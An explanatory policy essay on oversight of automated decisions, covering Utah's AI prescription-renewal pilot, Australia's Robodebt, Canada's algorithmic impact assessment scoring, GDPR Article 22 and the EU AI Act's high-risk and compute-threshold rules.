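Prescribing a drug for diabetes or high blood pressure would probably be grade III on the regulators' grid, because the output is a treatment and the condition is serious. Doctronic's main evidence beforehand was much weaker than IDx's. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the company told Utah that its AI matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 cases. Those were urgent-care cases, not renewals, and the company reviewed them itself. In the same study, the AI matched the doctor's diagnosis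 in only four out of five cases, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Treatment plans can match even when diagnoses differ, for instance if both conditions call for rest and fluids, so the 99.2% is little evidence of whether the AI would notice a blood-pressure drug starting to harm a patient's kidneys.

The pilot is supposed to supply the missing evidence by reducing doctors' review in stages. At first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. Later, the AI sends renewals by itself and doctors check them afterwards. In the final stage, doctors check only a random 10%.

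TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises the state's published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who thought 31% of these referrals were overcautious.

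For every 1,000 requests, the AI would therefore recommend 720 renewals, and the doctor would want to know more about roughly 65 of them before agreeing. Without the doctor, those 65 would go to the pharmacy. Most may be harmless. Utah's AI office reports that the company rated the AI's disagreements with doctors as no risk, minor risk or "minor-to-moderate risk", and a missing test result is less serious than a dangerous prescription. But 91% is well below 99.2%, and it was measured on the task the AI is meant to take over.

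The 91% may also overstate how well the AI performed, because the doctors judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the doctor might not have been able to tell. The triage nurse who reads only a program's summary has the same problem. To find such omissions, the state would need doctors to take some patients' histories independently.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents. An outside team that tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. In October a doctor still had to approve every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The safety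 record therefore covers an AI with a doctor checking all its work, and there are no results yet for the AI alone.

### How much 250 reviews can prove

Fortune and Medical Economics report that doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI handles that class by itself. Healthesystems describes the first stage as 250 patients in total, followed by 1,000 patients whose renewals doctors review afterwards. Drug Topics (2026) also refers to the first 250 requests, without mentioning drug classes. If 250 reviews had to cover 190 drugs, doctors would see an average of only one or two renewals of each drug before the first stage ended.

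Even 250 reviews per class without an error would not rule out an error rate of about 1%. Suppose doctors reviewed 250 renewals of blood-pressure drugs and found no errors. If the AI's true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)²⁵⁰, which falls to about 5% when p is 1.2%. So the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, or 12 wrong renewals in every 1,000, with 95% confidence. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3/n after n cases without an error. By that rule, doctors would have to review 3,000 renewals without finding an error to bring the limit down to one in 1,000.

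Whether a 1.2% error rate is acceptable depends on the drug. It might be for a skin cream, but with a drug that can cause dangerous bleeding, 12 mistakes in 1,000 could put several people in hospital. A single figure for all drug classes doesn't reflect this difference, though the regulators' grid was designed to take it into account.

The AI is unlikely to complete 250 reviews without an error unless the state defines "error" narrowly. At the rate of the first five months, doctors would ask for more information in 22 or 23 of every 250 recommended renewals, so the state needs a rule for which disagreements count as errors. Press accounts of the pilot give the number of reviews but no level of agreement that the AI must reach. Without such a level, an AI could complete all 250 while performing badly. Origo does report that the authorities can allow more independence only if the results of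 earlier stages justify it, but this leaves the pass mark to their judgement, whereas IDx had to meet a fixed minimum.

The later random checks are also limited because they can miss rare errors. Suppose the AI misses a dangerous drug interaction in 10 out of 10,000 renewals. If doctors checked a random 10% of the renewals, they would have a 35% chance of seeing none of the ten mistakes (0.9¹⁰). When they did find one, the patient would already have the drug. Random checks are good for noticing that a system has become generally worse, but catching rare and serious errors requires checks that concentrate on risky drugs and on patients who take many drugs.

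### Doctors' objections and the case from access

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after the state had signed the agreement. In April the board asked for an immediate suspension, arguing that a renewal is a medical decision that requires reassessing the patient, checking for side effects and new drug interactions, and making sure the medicine still works. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, says in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and the doctor then has to work out whether the drug is causing it.

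The state refused to suspend the pilot and found that the system was "operating safely at the standard of care", as quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) based its reply on the fact that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill. That was a good reason not to stop the first stage, but it didn't answer the board's objection to the later stages, in which physicians no longer review every refill. The state did drop two drugs from the list after the criticism.

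In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians. Doctors' organisations have an interest in keeping prescribing for doctors, and renewals bring in paid appointments, so their objections should be checked against evidence. The pilot's results provide some support for them, since doctors wanted more information for one in eleven recommended renewals. Another worry is that doctors lose skills they no longer practise, and this applies to all delegation of this kind.

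The case for the pilot is that many patients don't get a careful reassessment now. Some wait weeks for an appointment and run out of a drug they need. Utah officials cite rising costs and the shortage of rural doctors. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz stresses the harm done when patients don't take their medicine. A fair evaluation would therefore compare the number of people harmed by wrong renewals with the number harmed by late or missed ones.

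Nobody has made that comparison yet. Utah's AI office wrote in its status report that it had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages. Individuals had told the office that the service helped by being available at all hours and in several languages. Nau, a pharmacist quoted in Drug Topics, doubts that the system will reach people who lack internet access or are uncomfortable with technology. He also expects that many patients will learn they have no refills left only from the pharmacy, which will then contact their usual doctor as before.

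The argument from access is strongest for patients with a stable condition who would otherwise go without a low-risk drug, and much weaker for those whose doctor would have renewed the prescription the same day. IDx's trial could rely on published evidence that fewer than half of patients were getting the recommended examination. Utah would need a similar figure for renewals, which it could get by asking each patient what they would have done without the service.

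### Who may let an AI prescribe

Under US law, a prescription normally has to come from a licensed professional. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that neither state nor federal law technically allows AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Utah's AI office can agree to relax an existing rule for one product for a limited time, though according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* only together with the agency that regulates the field. Its agreement with Doctronic (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) includes the state's professional licensing division and lasts 12 months.

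A state can't waive federal law, so the pilot depends on the FDA's continued restraint. Oddly, the FDA required a trial, a named camera and a protocol for software changes for IDx-DR, which only refers people to a specialist, but has so far left the state to oversee a program that supplies drugs. Michelle Mello of Stanford, in commentary summarised by TechTarget, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes major changes to a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again, a danger that the special controls for IDx-DR address.

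The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in January 2025, would allow an AI to count under federal law as a practitioner who may prescribe drugs, if the state had authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the technology. Requiring both would improve on Utah's arrangement, because the FDA would examine the evidence for the software while the state decided how far to trust it in practice. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania has instead proposed a licensing system for AI, according to TechTarget. This resembles Yang and colleagues' idea of licensing surgical robots and would raise the same difficulty over software updates.

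It is also unclear who is accountable for a bad prescription renewal. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the AI and, the company says, holds it to the same legal standard as a doctor. Insurance can compensate an injured patient, but compensation alone is not accountability. Mello finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if errors injure patients. The developer of IDx-DR has at least said publicly that it is liable.

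Utah announced three more pilots in October, described in Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). August AI will renew prescriptions much as Doctronic does, and Expect Fitness will plan exercises for pelvic floor problems. The third company, Nolla Health, prescribes acne treatments to patients who have never had them. Its app analyses photographs of the patient's face and chooses among eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

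A doctor reviews prescriptions for Nolla's first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400 patients, a doctor reviews them weekly, after they go out. Later, a doctor checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. By the rule of three, even if 100 prescriptions contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. That rate is easier to accept than Doctronic's 1.2% because the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and acne would be only grade II on the regulators' grid even though the AI chooses the treatment. Nolla also met the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician the board chose will oversee the reviews.

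Each Nolla prescription will carry a clinician's name, although an AI will write it. Once reviews cover only 10% of prescriptions, the named clinician may never have seen the patient, the photographs or the prescription. A patient who has a bad reaction would know whom to call, but that clinician might not be able to explain why the AI chose the drug.

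## Automated government decisions in Australia and Canada

Taking money from people requires much less capable software than prescribing drugs for them. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from the mid-2010s until 2019, claimed debts from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients, using a calculation simple enough to do by hand. A Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

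### Income averaging

An Australian's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for the year. Robodebt divided that total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with the earnings the person had declared. If the average was higher, the person appeared to have hidden income.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and spends the other half on benefits, earning nothing. Averaging the A$26,000 total over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 in each, including the 13 in which the person had no earnings. Suppose also that the full benefit is A$700 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. The person correctly received A$700, but somebody earning A$1,000 would have been entitled to only A$300. The calculation therefore shows an overpayment of A$400 a fortnight, or A$5,200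 in total, although the person owes nothing.

Averaging works for people who earn the same amount all year but fails for those with casual, seasonal or interrupted work, who are also likely to need benefits for part of a year. For the person in the example, averaging can only overstate income during the months on benefits, because it moves income into them from the months of work.

A more capable program would have done no better with the same data. An annual income of A$26,000 could belong to an honest person who lost a job or to a dishonest one who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and declared none of it. Telling them apart requires payslips or bank statements. Averaging is defensible as a way to choose which files to check. Robodebt went wrong by treating the average as proof of a debt unless the person could disprove it, sometimes years later, when few people still have their payslips.

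A trigger set at an advanced level of capability would not have covered Robodebt. Dividing a total by 26 is well within level 1 of the OECD's knowledge scale. The calculation gives the same answer every time, so it would get a perfect score on the consistency metric that Rabanser and colleagues used for AI agents. A test of its arithmetic would have found no errors. A rule based on impact could have covered the scheme, since a false debt of several thousand dollars is serious for someone with little money. So could a rule based on autonomy, since officials had stopped doing most of the checking.

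### Canada's alternative

Canada's federal government grades automated systems by the effects of their decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for federal departments, wrote the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The directive launched in March 2019, according to the Secretariat's *Progress on AI in government*. New systems had to comply from April 2020, and the government has amended the directive three times since, most recently in June 2025.

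The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an automated decision system as any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The definition explicitly includes systems based on fixed rules, so it would have covered a Canadian equivalent of Robodebt, however simple its arithmetic. The Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the rules apply even where an officer makes the final decision, whereas European rights against automated decisions mostly apply only where no human has a meaningful role. The Canadian rules protect businesses, foreigners and federal employees as well as Canadian citizens.

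Before a system goes into use, the senior official responsible for the programme, normally an assistant deputy minister, must ensure that the department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publishes the results. The assessment gives the system an impact level from I to IV, which determines the safeguards it needs. One duty at every level is to consult the department's lawyers from the concept stage. This is the duty most relevant to a scheme that turned out to be illegal, though it helps only if officials act on the advice.

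### How answers become a score

The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk score as a percentage of 169 determines the level. The points below assume rounding to the nearest whole percentage, and the descriptions of effects come from the 2023 directive.

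| Level | Share of maximum | Points | Typical effects of a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | 0–43 | Little or none, reversible and brief |
| II | 26–50% | 44–85 | Moderate, likely reversible and short-term |
| III | 51–75% | 86–127 | High, difficult to reverse and ongoing |
| IV | 76–100% | 128–169 | Very high, irreversible and perpetual |

Fewer than a third of the points that determine a system's impact level come from the questions about impact. Those questions are worth 52 points and cover effects on rights, health, income and the environment, how long the effects last and whether they are reversible. Questions about data are worth 55. A system that scored the maximum for impact and type of decision, and zero for everything else, would have 60 points, or 36%, which is only Level II.

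A real system is unlikely to score like this, because decisions about people almost always use personal information, which adds points. But a single total still lets harmless data offset a harmful decision, and averaging the steps of a robotic operation has the same problem. The Secretariat could fix the scoring by setting a minimum level for any decision with irreversible effects.

A department deducts 15% from its risk score if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, which means 62 of the 77. With fewer, it deducts nothing. Departments earn points for measures such as consulting outsiders, testing data for bias, keeping an audit trail and giving people a way to challenge decisions.

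A system with 100 risk points is at 59%, in Level III. The deduction lowers it to 85 points, or 50%, in Level II. This usefully encourages departments to build in records and appeals early. However, the level is supposed to determine which safeguards a system needs, and the deduction can exempt a department from some safeguards because it adopted others. The measures that a level requires can lower that level only after the department completes a new assessment.

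The rule for unknown answers is harder to defend. Officials who don't know the answer to a question are supposed to choose the option with the lowest score, so a department that knows less about its system can end up with a lower impact level. A benefits agency could just as easily apply the opposite rule, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed for weapons, and rate a system as riskier when the evidence is weak.

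### What each level requires

The 2023 directive set these requirements:

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | General explanation published | Individual reasons for any refusal | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
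| Final decision | Can be automated | Can be automated | Human | Human |
| Senior approval | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

A deputy head is the top official in a department, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers. A department could publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts.

The line between Levels II and III matters most, and a single point in the assessment score can move a system from one level to the other. At Level II, a program can refuse someone a benefit without any officer looking at the case, as long as the person gets an explanation. At Level III, a human has to make the decision and the head of the department has to approve the system.

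The amendments of June 2025 were meant to increase transparency, give senior officials more responsibility and improve testing and monitoring. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft from the preceding November, proposed giving people notice at every level. An assistant deputy minister would have to approve systems at Levels I and II, which previously needed no approval. Even at those levels, humans would take part in quality control and be able to override the system. At Levels III and IV, they would have to review its output for accuracy and appropriateness, as well as make the final decision.

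The final text differs from the draft, and the draft's section numbers don't match those in the current assessment guidance. Under that guidance, the requirements for peer review and human involvement still become stricter as the level rises.

Two other proposals in the draft would have been particularly useful against a scheme like Robodebt. Departments would have to record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and use these records to find and correct problems. If thousands of people complain that they never earned the income in their file, a record of those complaints can reveal a fault in the method that officers handling each complaint separately may never see. Departments would also have to make appeals timely, effective and easy to reach. The draft was weaker than the 2023 version in one respect, since it no longer required departments to release the source code of software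 written for the government.

### One benefits program in two roles

Suppose a department has a program that reads applications for a disability benefit. At first the program recommends an outcome and an officer decides. Later, to save time, the department lets the program refuse weak applications by itself. The scores below are invented, but the areas and their maximum scores come from the current assessment.

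| Area | Maximum | Program recommends | Program refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 11 | 11 |
| System | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 7 | 7 |
| Decision | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Impact | 52 | 25 | 33 |
| Data | 55 | 28 | 28 |
| Total | 169 | 82 | 90 |
| Share and level | | 49%, Level II | 53%, Level III |

The software and the share of applications it judges correctly are the same in both columns, and only the answers about impact differ. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), officials must state whether automation is full or partial, whether the project greatly changes the work of staff, how long the effects of a decision could last, and how badly the system could affect people it wrongly includes or overlooks. All four answers could become worse once no officer reads the application. For example, a wrong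 refusal that an officer might have corrected the same day would last until the applicant won an appeal.

At Level III, a human must make the final decision, so the department can't let the program refuse applications alone. The department could get around this by collecting 62 mitigation points. The deduction would reduce the score from 90 to 76.5, or 45%, and return the program to Level II, where this is allowed. Good records and an appeals process would make a wrong refusal easier to correct, but the applicant would still have to notice the mistake and have the strength to fight it, which is a lot to ask of someone applying for a disability benefit.

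The two roles also show why the department has to repeat the assessment when a system's use changes. When the program only recommends, it is at Level II, and an official could read the Level II rules and conclude that the officer is optional. But removing the officer changes the answers on the assessment, which moves the program to Level III. The directive requires an update when a system's scope or functionality changes, so it covers an open change of role. It is less likely to catch a gradual change, in which officers still sign every refusal but stop reading the applications, because the answers on the form would stay the same.

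### How one department scored itself

Employment and Social Development Canada published an assessment of a model for sorting benefit claims. The department runs Employment Insurance, the federal benefit for people who lose their jobs, and its officers have to recalculate a claim when new information arrives, such as a corrected employment record. *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* reports about 300,000 recalculations a year since 2013 and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. To reduce the backlog, the department trained the model on old claims to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The programme could then close the cases with no expected change and give officers the others.

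The department used an earlier version of the questionnaire, and the system scored 30 points, which put it at Level I. Questions about data accounted for 18 of those points. The system got 4 points for connecting to other computer systems and only 1 for its effect on people's economic interests, which the department rated as "little to no impact". The department gave the same rating to effects on rights, dignity, health and the environment, for one point each. It also answered that its clients were not particularly vulnerable and that the stakes were not very high, although the clients were people who had claimed unemployment benefits.

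Some of these ratings may be right, since most recalculations might involve small sums and the model dealt with claims that had ended or gone dormant. But the department's reasons contain little that outsiders can check. To explain its ratings for rights and for dignity, it repeated a paragraph on how the model would reduce the backlog and help officers prioritise, but those benefits don't show that the model's mistakes do little harm.

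The department did give a figure for economic effects, reporting that the model is 90% accurate at spotting claims where the benefit stays the same. This could mean two things. If 90% of the cases marked "no change" really have none, closing 100,000 of them would leave 10,000 mistakes. Some of the people affected would be owed money, which the department calls the worst case. If the model instead finds 90% of all unchanged claims, the figure doesn't show how many of the closed cases are mistakes. Because the assessment is supposed to measure harm, it should have specified which meaning was intended.

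The department planned random manual checks of claims marked as unchanged, and an officer would recalculate any claim that a client asked about. Enough random checks could measure the error rate. Relying on clients to ask is a much weaker check, because people who don't know they are owed money have no reason to ask. At Level I under the rules of the time, the department didn't have to notify clients that a model was involved.

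The department's answer about autonomy is also questionable. It described the system as partial automation that supports an officer, which is accurate for the claims the model sends to officers. But when the model predicts no change, the programme closes the claim with only a chance of a spot check, so the model comes close to making the decision.

### Who checks the score

Peer review is the main protection against an overly generous assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells reviewers to start by checking the department's answers. If they find discrepancies that call for a new assessment, the review should stop until the department has dealt with them. Reviewers normally need at least five years of relevant experience, and the guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review.

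Peer review begins only at Level II, so if a department scores a system too low and places it at Level I, no reviewer will check the department's answers. The Employment Insurance model, for example, needed no peer review. Auditing a random sample of Level I assessments would close this gap at modest cost.

Departments also choose their own reviewers and may pay them. The guide treats payment as a possible conflict of interest and recommends experts from outside the department. It warns against departments reviewing each other's work, since each might be too lenient with the other. A department can reject the reviewer's recommendations if it gives reasons, and it can publish a summary instead of the full review. These arrangements are reasonable for a department that wants to find its mistakes, but they are a weak check on one that is determined to launch its system.

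The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* points out that Canada's process relies on self-assessment, as do similar tools from the government of Dubai and a university in Ghana. Self-assessment has the advantage that the department knows its system and clients better than an outsider does, but the same department also wants the backlog to shrink. Publishing the answers helps because anyone can read those for Employment Insurance and disagree with them.

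The duty to publish assessments has led departments to publish some, including for programmes where a wrong decision could seriously hurt someone. The Open Government Portal has one for automation that supports decisions on veterans' disability benefits and another for veterans' mental health benefits. It also has assessments for the recognition of vaccination certificates in ArriveCAN, the government's travel app, and, since June 2025, for inspections of employers under the temporary foreign worker programme.

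These published assessments can't show how many are missing. Someone would have to compare them with a complete list of the systems in use to find those that lack a required assessment. The November 2024 draft would have helped by requiring departments to send the Secretariat a summary of how each system met the directive before launching it, and requiring the Secretariat to publish an annual overview. But a department that wrongly believed its system was outside the rules would presumably still send nothing.

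The 2023 directive exempted test systems and bodies that answer directly to Parliament, such as the Auditor General and the Chief Electoral Officer. The 2021 version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also exempted national security systems. Exempting national security systems leaves some of the most consequential decisions a government makes about individuals outside the rules, and the people affected may have the least chance of learning why a decision went against them.

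The exemption for older systems is the most relevant to Robodebt. The directive covers only systems that a department developed or bought after 1 April 2020, so a Canadian equivalent built in 2016 could have kept running without an assessment. Older systems often use simple, fixed rules that nobody has reviewed for years, and officials may have forgotten the assumptions behind them.

Enforcement is left largely to the government itself. Under the 2023 directive, the Treasury Board could respond to a breach with any measure it considered appropriate and the Financial Administration Act allowed. The directive set no fixed penalty and had no provision for switching off a system if its assessment was missing or wrong. The 2024 draft omitted the section on consequences, although the government's general rules on compliance may still have applied. If an unassessed system refuses someone a benefit,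 they can use whatever appeal already exists for that benefit, but they would first have to find out that the system was involved.

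## Laws on automated decisions in Europe and California

Unlike Canada's directive, which sets rules for government departments, European law gives a right to the person affected by a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. It applies to companies as well as governments, regardless of how capable the software is.

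### When Article 22 applies

Article 22 has two well-known conditions. The decision must be based solely on automated processing, and it must either have a legal effect on the person or affect them "similarly significantly". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final word on what EU law means, counts a third condition in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), that there must be a "decision".

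Losing a benefit is a legal effect. The GDPR's examples of other significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human involvement. Article 22 covers any automated processing of personal data, even by software as simple as Robodebt's division by 26.

Although Article 22 describes a right, the CJEU treats it as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. There are three exceptions:

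- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Under the first and third exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that a law relying on the second exception must guarantee the same rights. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health records.

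This human intervention usually comes after the automated decision, and only for people who ask. Canada's directive instead requires a human to make the final decision at its two highest impact levels.

### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German company, sells lenders a score that predicts whether a person will repay a loan. It puts the person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the group did. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

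If SCHUFA had been right that it had decided nothing, it wouldn't have owed OQ an explanation. The bank couldn't have given her a proper one either, because lenders generally don't know how the agency calculates a score. A bank could also have avoided Article 22 by having an employee confirm each refusal.

In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that producing a credit score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The score therefore affected the applicant significantly before anyone at the bank reviewed the application. The ruling was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

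The ruling made credit scores subject to the prohibition, so SCHUFA could produce them only under one of the three exceptions. The German court had to decide whether German law provided one. It had serious doubts, because the statute regulates the use of scores but not their production.

The Court's test is how much the score influences the decision, so a bank can't take the score outside Article 22 just by adding a clerk. This is a better test than whether a human was present, but the Court gave no figure for "strongly". A bank that refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores resembles the banks in the case, but if it refuses 70, its lawyers could reasonably argue that the employees are deciding.

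It is also uncertain how far the ruling applies within a single organisation. The Court relied partly on the gap in legal protection that arises when one company calculates the score and another uses it. That gap doesn't exist when a benefits agency runs its own program, because the agency has all the information. An applicant could still argue that an official who nearly always follows the program isn't deciding anything. The Court's reasoning about influence supports this argument, but the judgment doesn't settle it.

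### What an explanation must contain

Under the GDPR, people subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. A court there found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to explain the logic, and another court then asked what the company had to do in practice.

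The CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises the answer. The company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of their data it used and how. For example, it could tell them how much their data would have had to differ to change the result. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because few customers could understand it. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

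An explanation like this would have exposed the flaw in Robodebt. Someone who had earned nothing for six months would have seen that the calculation treated them as earning A$1,000 a fortnight in that period. They would still have had to contest the debt, but they could have pointed to the error.

The GDPR guarantees this explanation only for decisions that fall under Article 22. A bank that gives its employees a real say over each loan may therefore owe applicants less information than one that leaves the decision to a program. This is a strange result, because an applicant at either bank may need to know about a wrong entry in their file.

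### The AI Act's high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act also covers systems that only assist a human. It puts the heaviest duties on two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first is products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. The second is systems for uses listed in the Act's third annex, including credit checks, decisions on public benefits, recruitment and law enforcement.

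The trigger is the system's intended use, regardless of how well it performs. The European Commission can add uses to the list, and *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the current text, shows the criteria for doing so. They include measures of autonomy, such as how independently a system acts and whether a human can override it, and measures of impact, such as how easily someone can reverse the outcome and how much power the user has over the people affected.

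A system on the list escapes the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it doesn't materially influence decisions. The Act gives four grounds for this exemption. Suppose a benefits office uses five programs:

| What the program does | Ground for exemption |
|---|---|
| Turns scanned letters into typed text | Narrow procedural task |
| Corrects the grammar of an officer's finished decision | Improves completed human work |
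| Flags decisions that depart from the office's usual pattern, for a colleague to review | Detects patterns without replacing human assessment |
| Collects the documents an officer will need | Preparatory task |
| Predicts which applicants are hiding income | None, because it profiles people |

Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, reliability or economic situation. A system on the list that does this is always high-risk, however minor its role. This rule closes most of the "preparatory task" loophole, since ranking applicants is profiling even if an officer makes the decision.

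Some of the loophole remains. A program that summarises an applicant's medical letters might count as preparatory if it makes no evaluation. If the program leaves out a diagnosis and the officer reads only the summary, it could still determine the outcome. The provider, which is usually the company that developed the system, judges for itself whether the exemption applies. It must record its reasons, register the system and give the authorities those reasons if they ask.

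The Act might not have covered Robodebt. It defines an AI system as one that "infers" how to produce its output, and Robodebt's fixed rule of dividing annual income by 26 hardly seems to qualify. Canada's definition explicitly includes systems that follow fixed rules.

### Oversight without a fixed standard

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. The organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

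The requirement that overseers have authority is valuable, because a clerk who can't refuse the program's recommendation is no safeguard. But Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every decision. The oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so it may be enough for a person to supervise the system with a stop button.

Article 14 sets a numerical requirement only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. This exception weakens the rule where people most need it, because a false match in those fields could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

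The Act treats accuracy similarly. Providers must test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, and must state the level of accuracy in the instructions. The law therefore requires a minimum score but does not specify it. This allows for differences between a benefits program and a medical scanner, but it also lets a provider choose a score it expects to reach.

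Public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit checks or for life and health insurance, must also assess such a system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment covers who the system could harm, how people will oversee it and how those affected can complain. They must send the results to a regulator. Unlike Canada's assessment, this one doesn't give the system an impact level that brings extra safeguards.

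The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army could use AI to choose whom to attack without meeting any of the Act's requirements, while a company that screens job applicants with AI must meet all those for high-risk systems. The EU has limited powers over national security, so the Act leaves autonomous weapons to national rules and the Geneva talks. Because the exclusion covers only systems used exclusively for these purposes, the Act would still apply to police use of a camera system that soldiers also use.

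### A presumption based on computing power

The closest thing to a capability threshold in the Act is a compute threshold of 10²⁵ training operations for general-purpose models. Under the Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is only presumed to have them, and the provider can try to rebut that presumption.

The amount of computation used to train a model is a rough proxy for its capability. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (adjustable values in the model) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Using 17 trillion tokens raises the total to about 1.02 × 10²⁵, which is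 over the threshold, although the two models would probably perform almost identically.

The presumption also has little to do with decisions about individuals. A lender's scoring formula might need very little computing and still be high-risk because of its use, while using a model far above 10²⁵ to write poems doesn't make it high-risk. The figure helps determine which developers must look for large-scale dangers, but it doesn't protect someone wrongly refused a loan by a small program.

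### What changed in 2026, and in Britain

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force a week earlier and postponed them. Leaseurope (2026), a trade association for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Until then, Article 14 does not require a bank or benefits agency to have its AI overseen, and the main legal protection is Article 22 of the GDPR.

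The Commission published the AI Omnibus proposal on 19 November 2025 as part of a package, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). In another part of the package, it proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make the contract exception much easier to use. The change doesn't seem to have become law. The AI Omnibus's full title, given in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), lists three laws that it amends, and the GDPR isn't one of them.

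Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has already relaxed its rules on automated decisions. A 2025 reform replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Organisations may automate most of their significant decisions if they provide safeguards, including a way to contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data.

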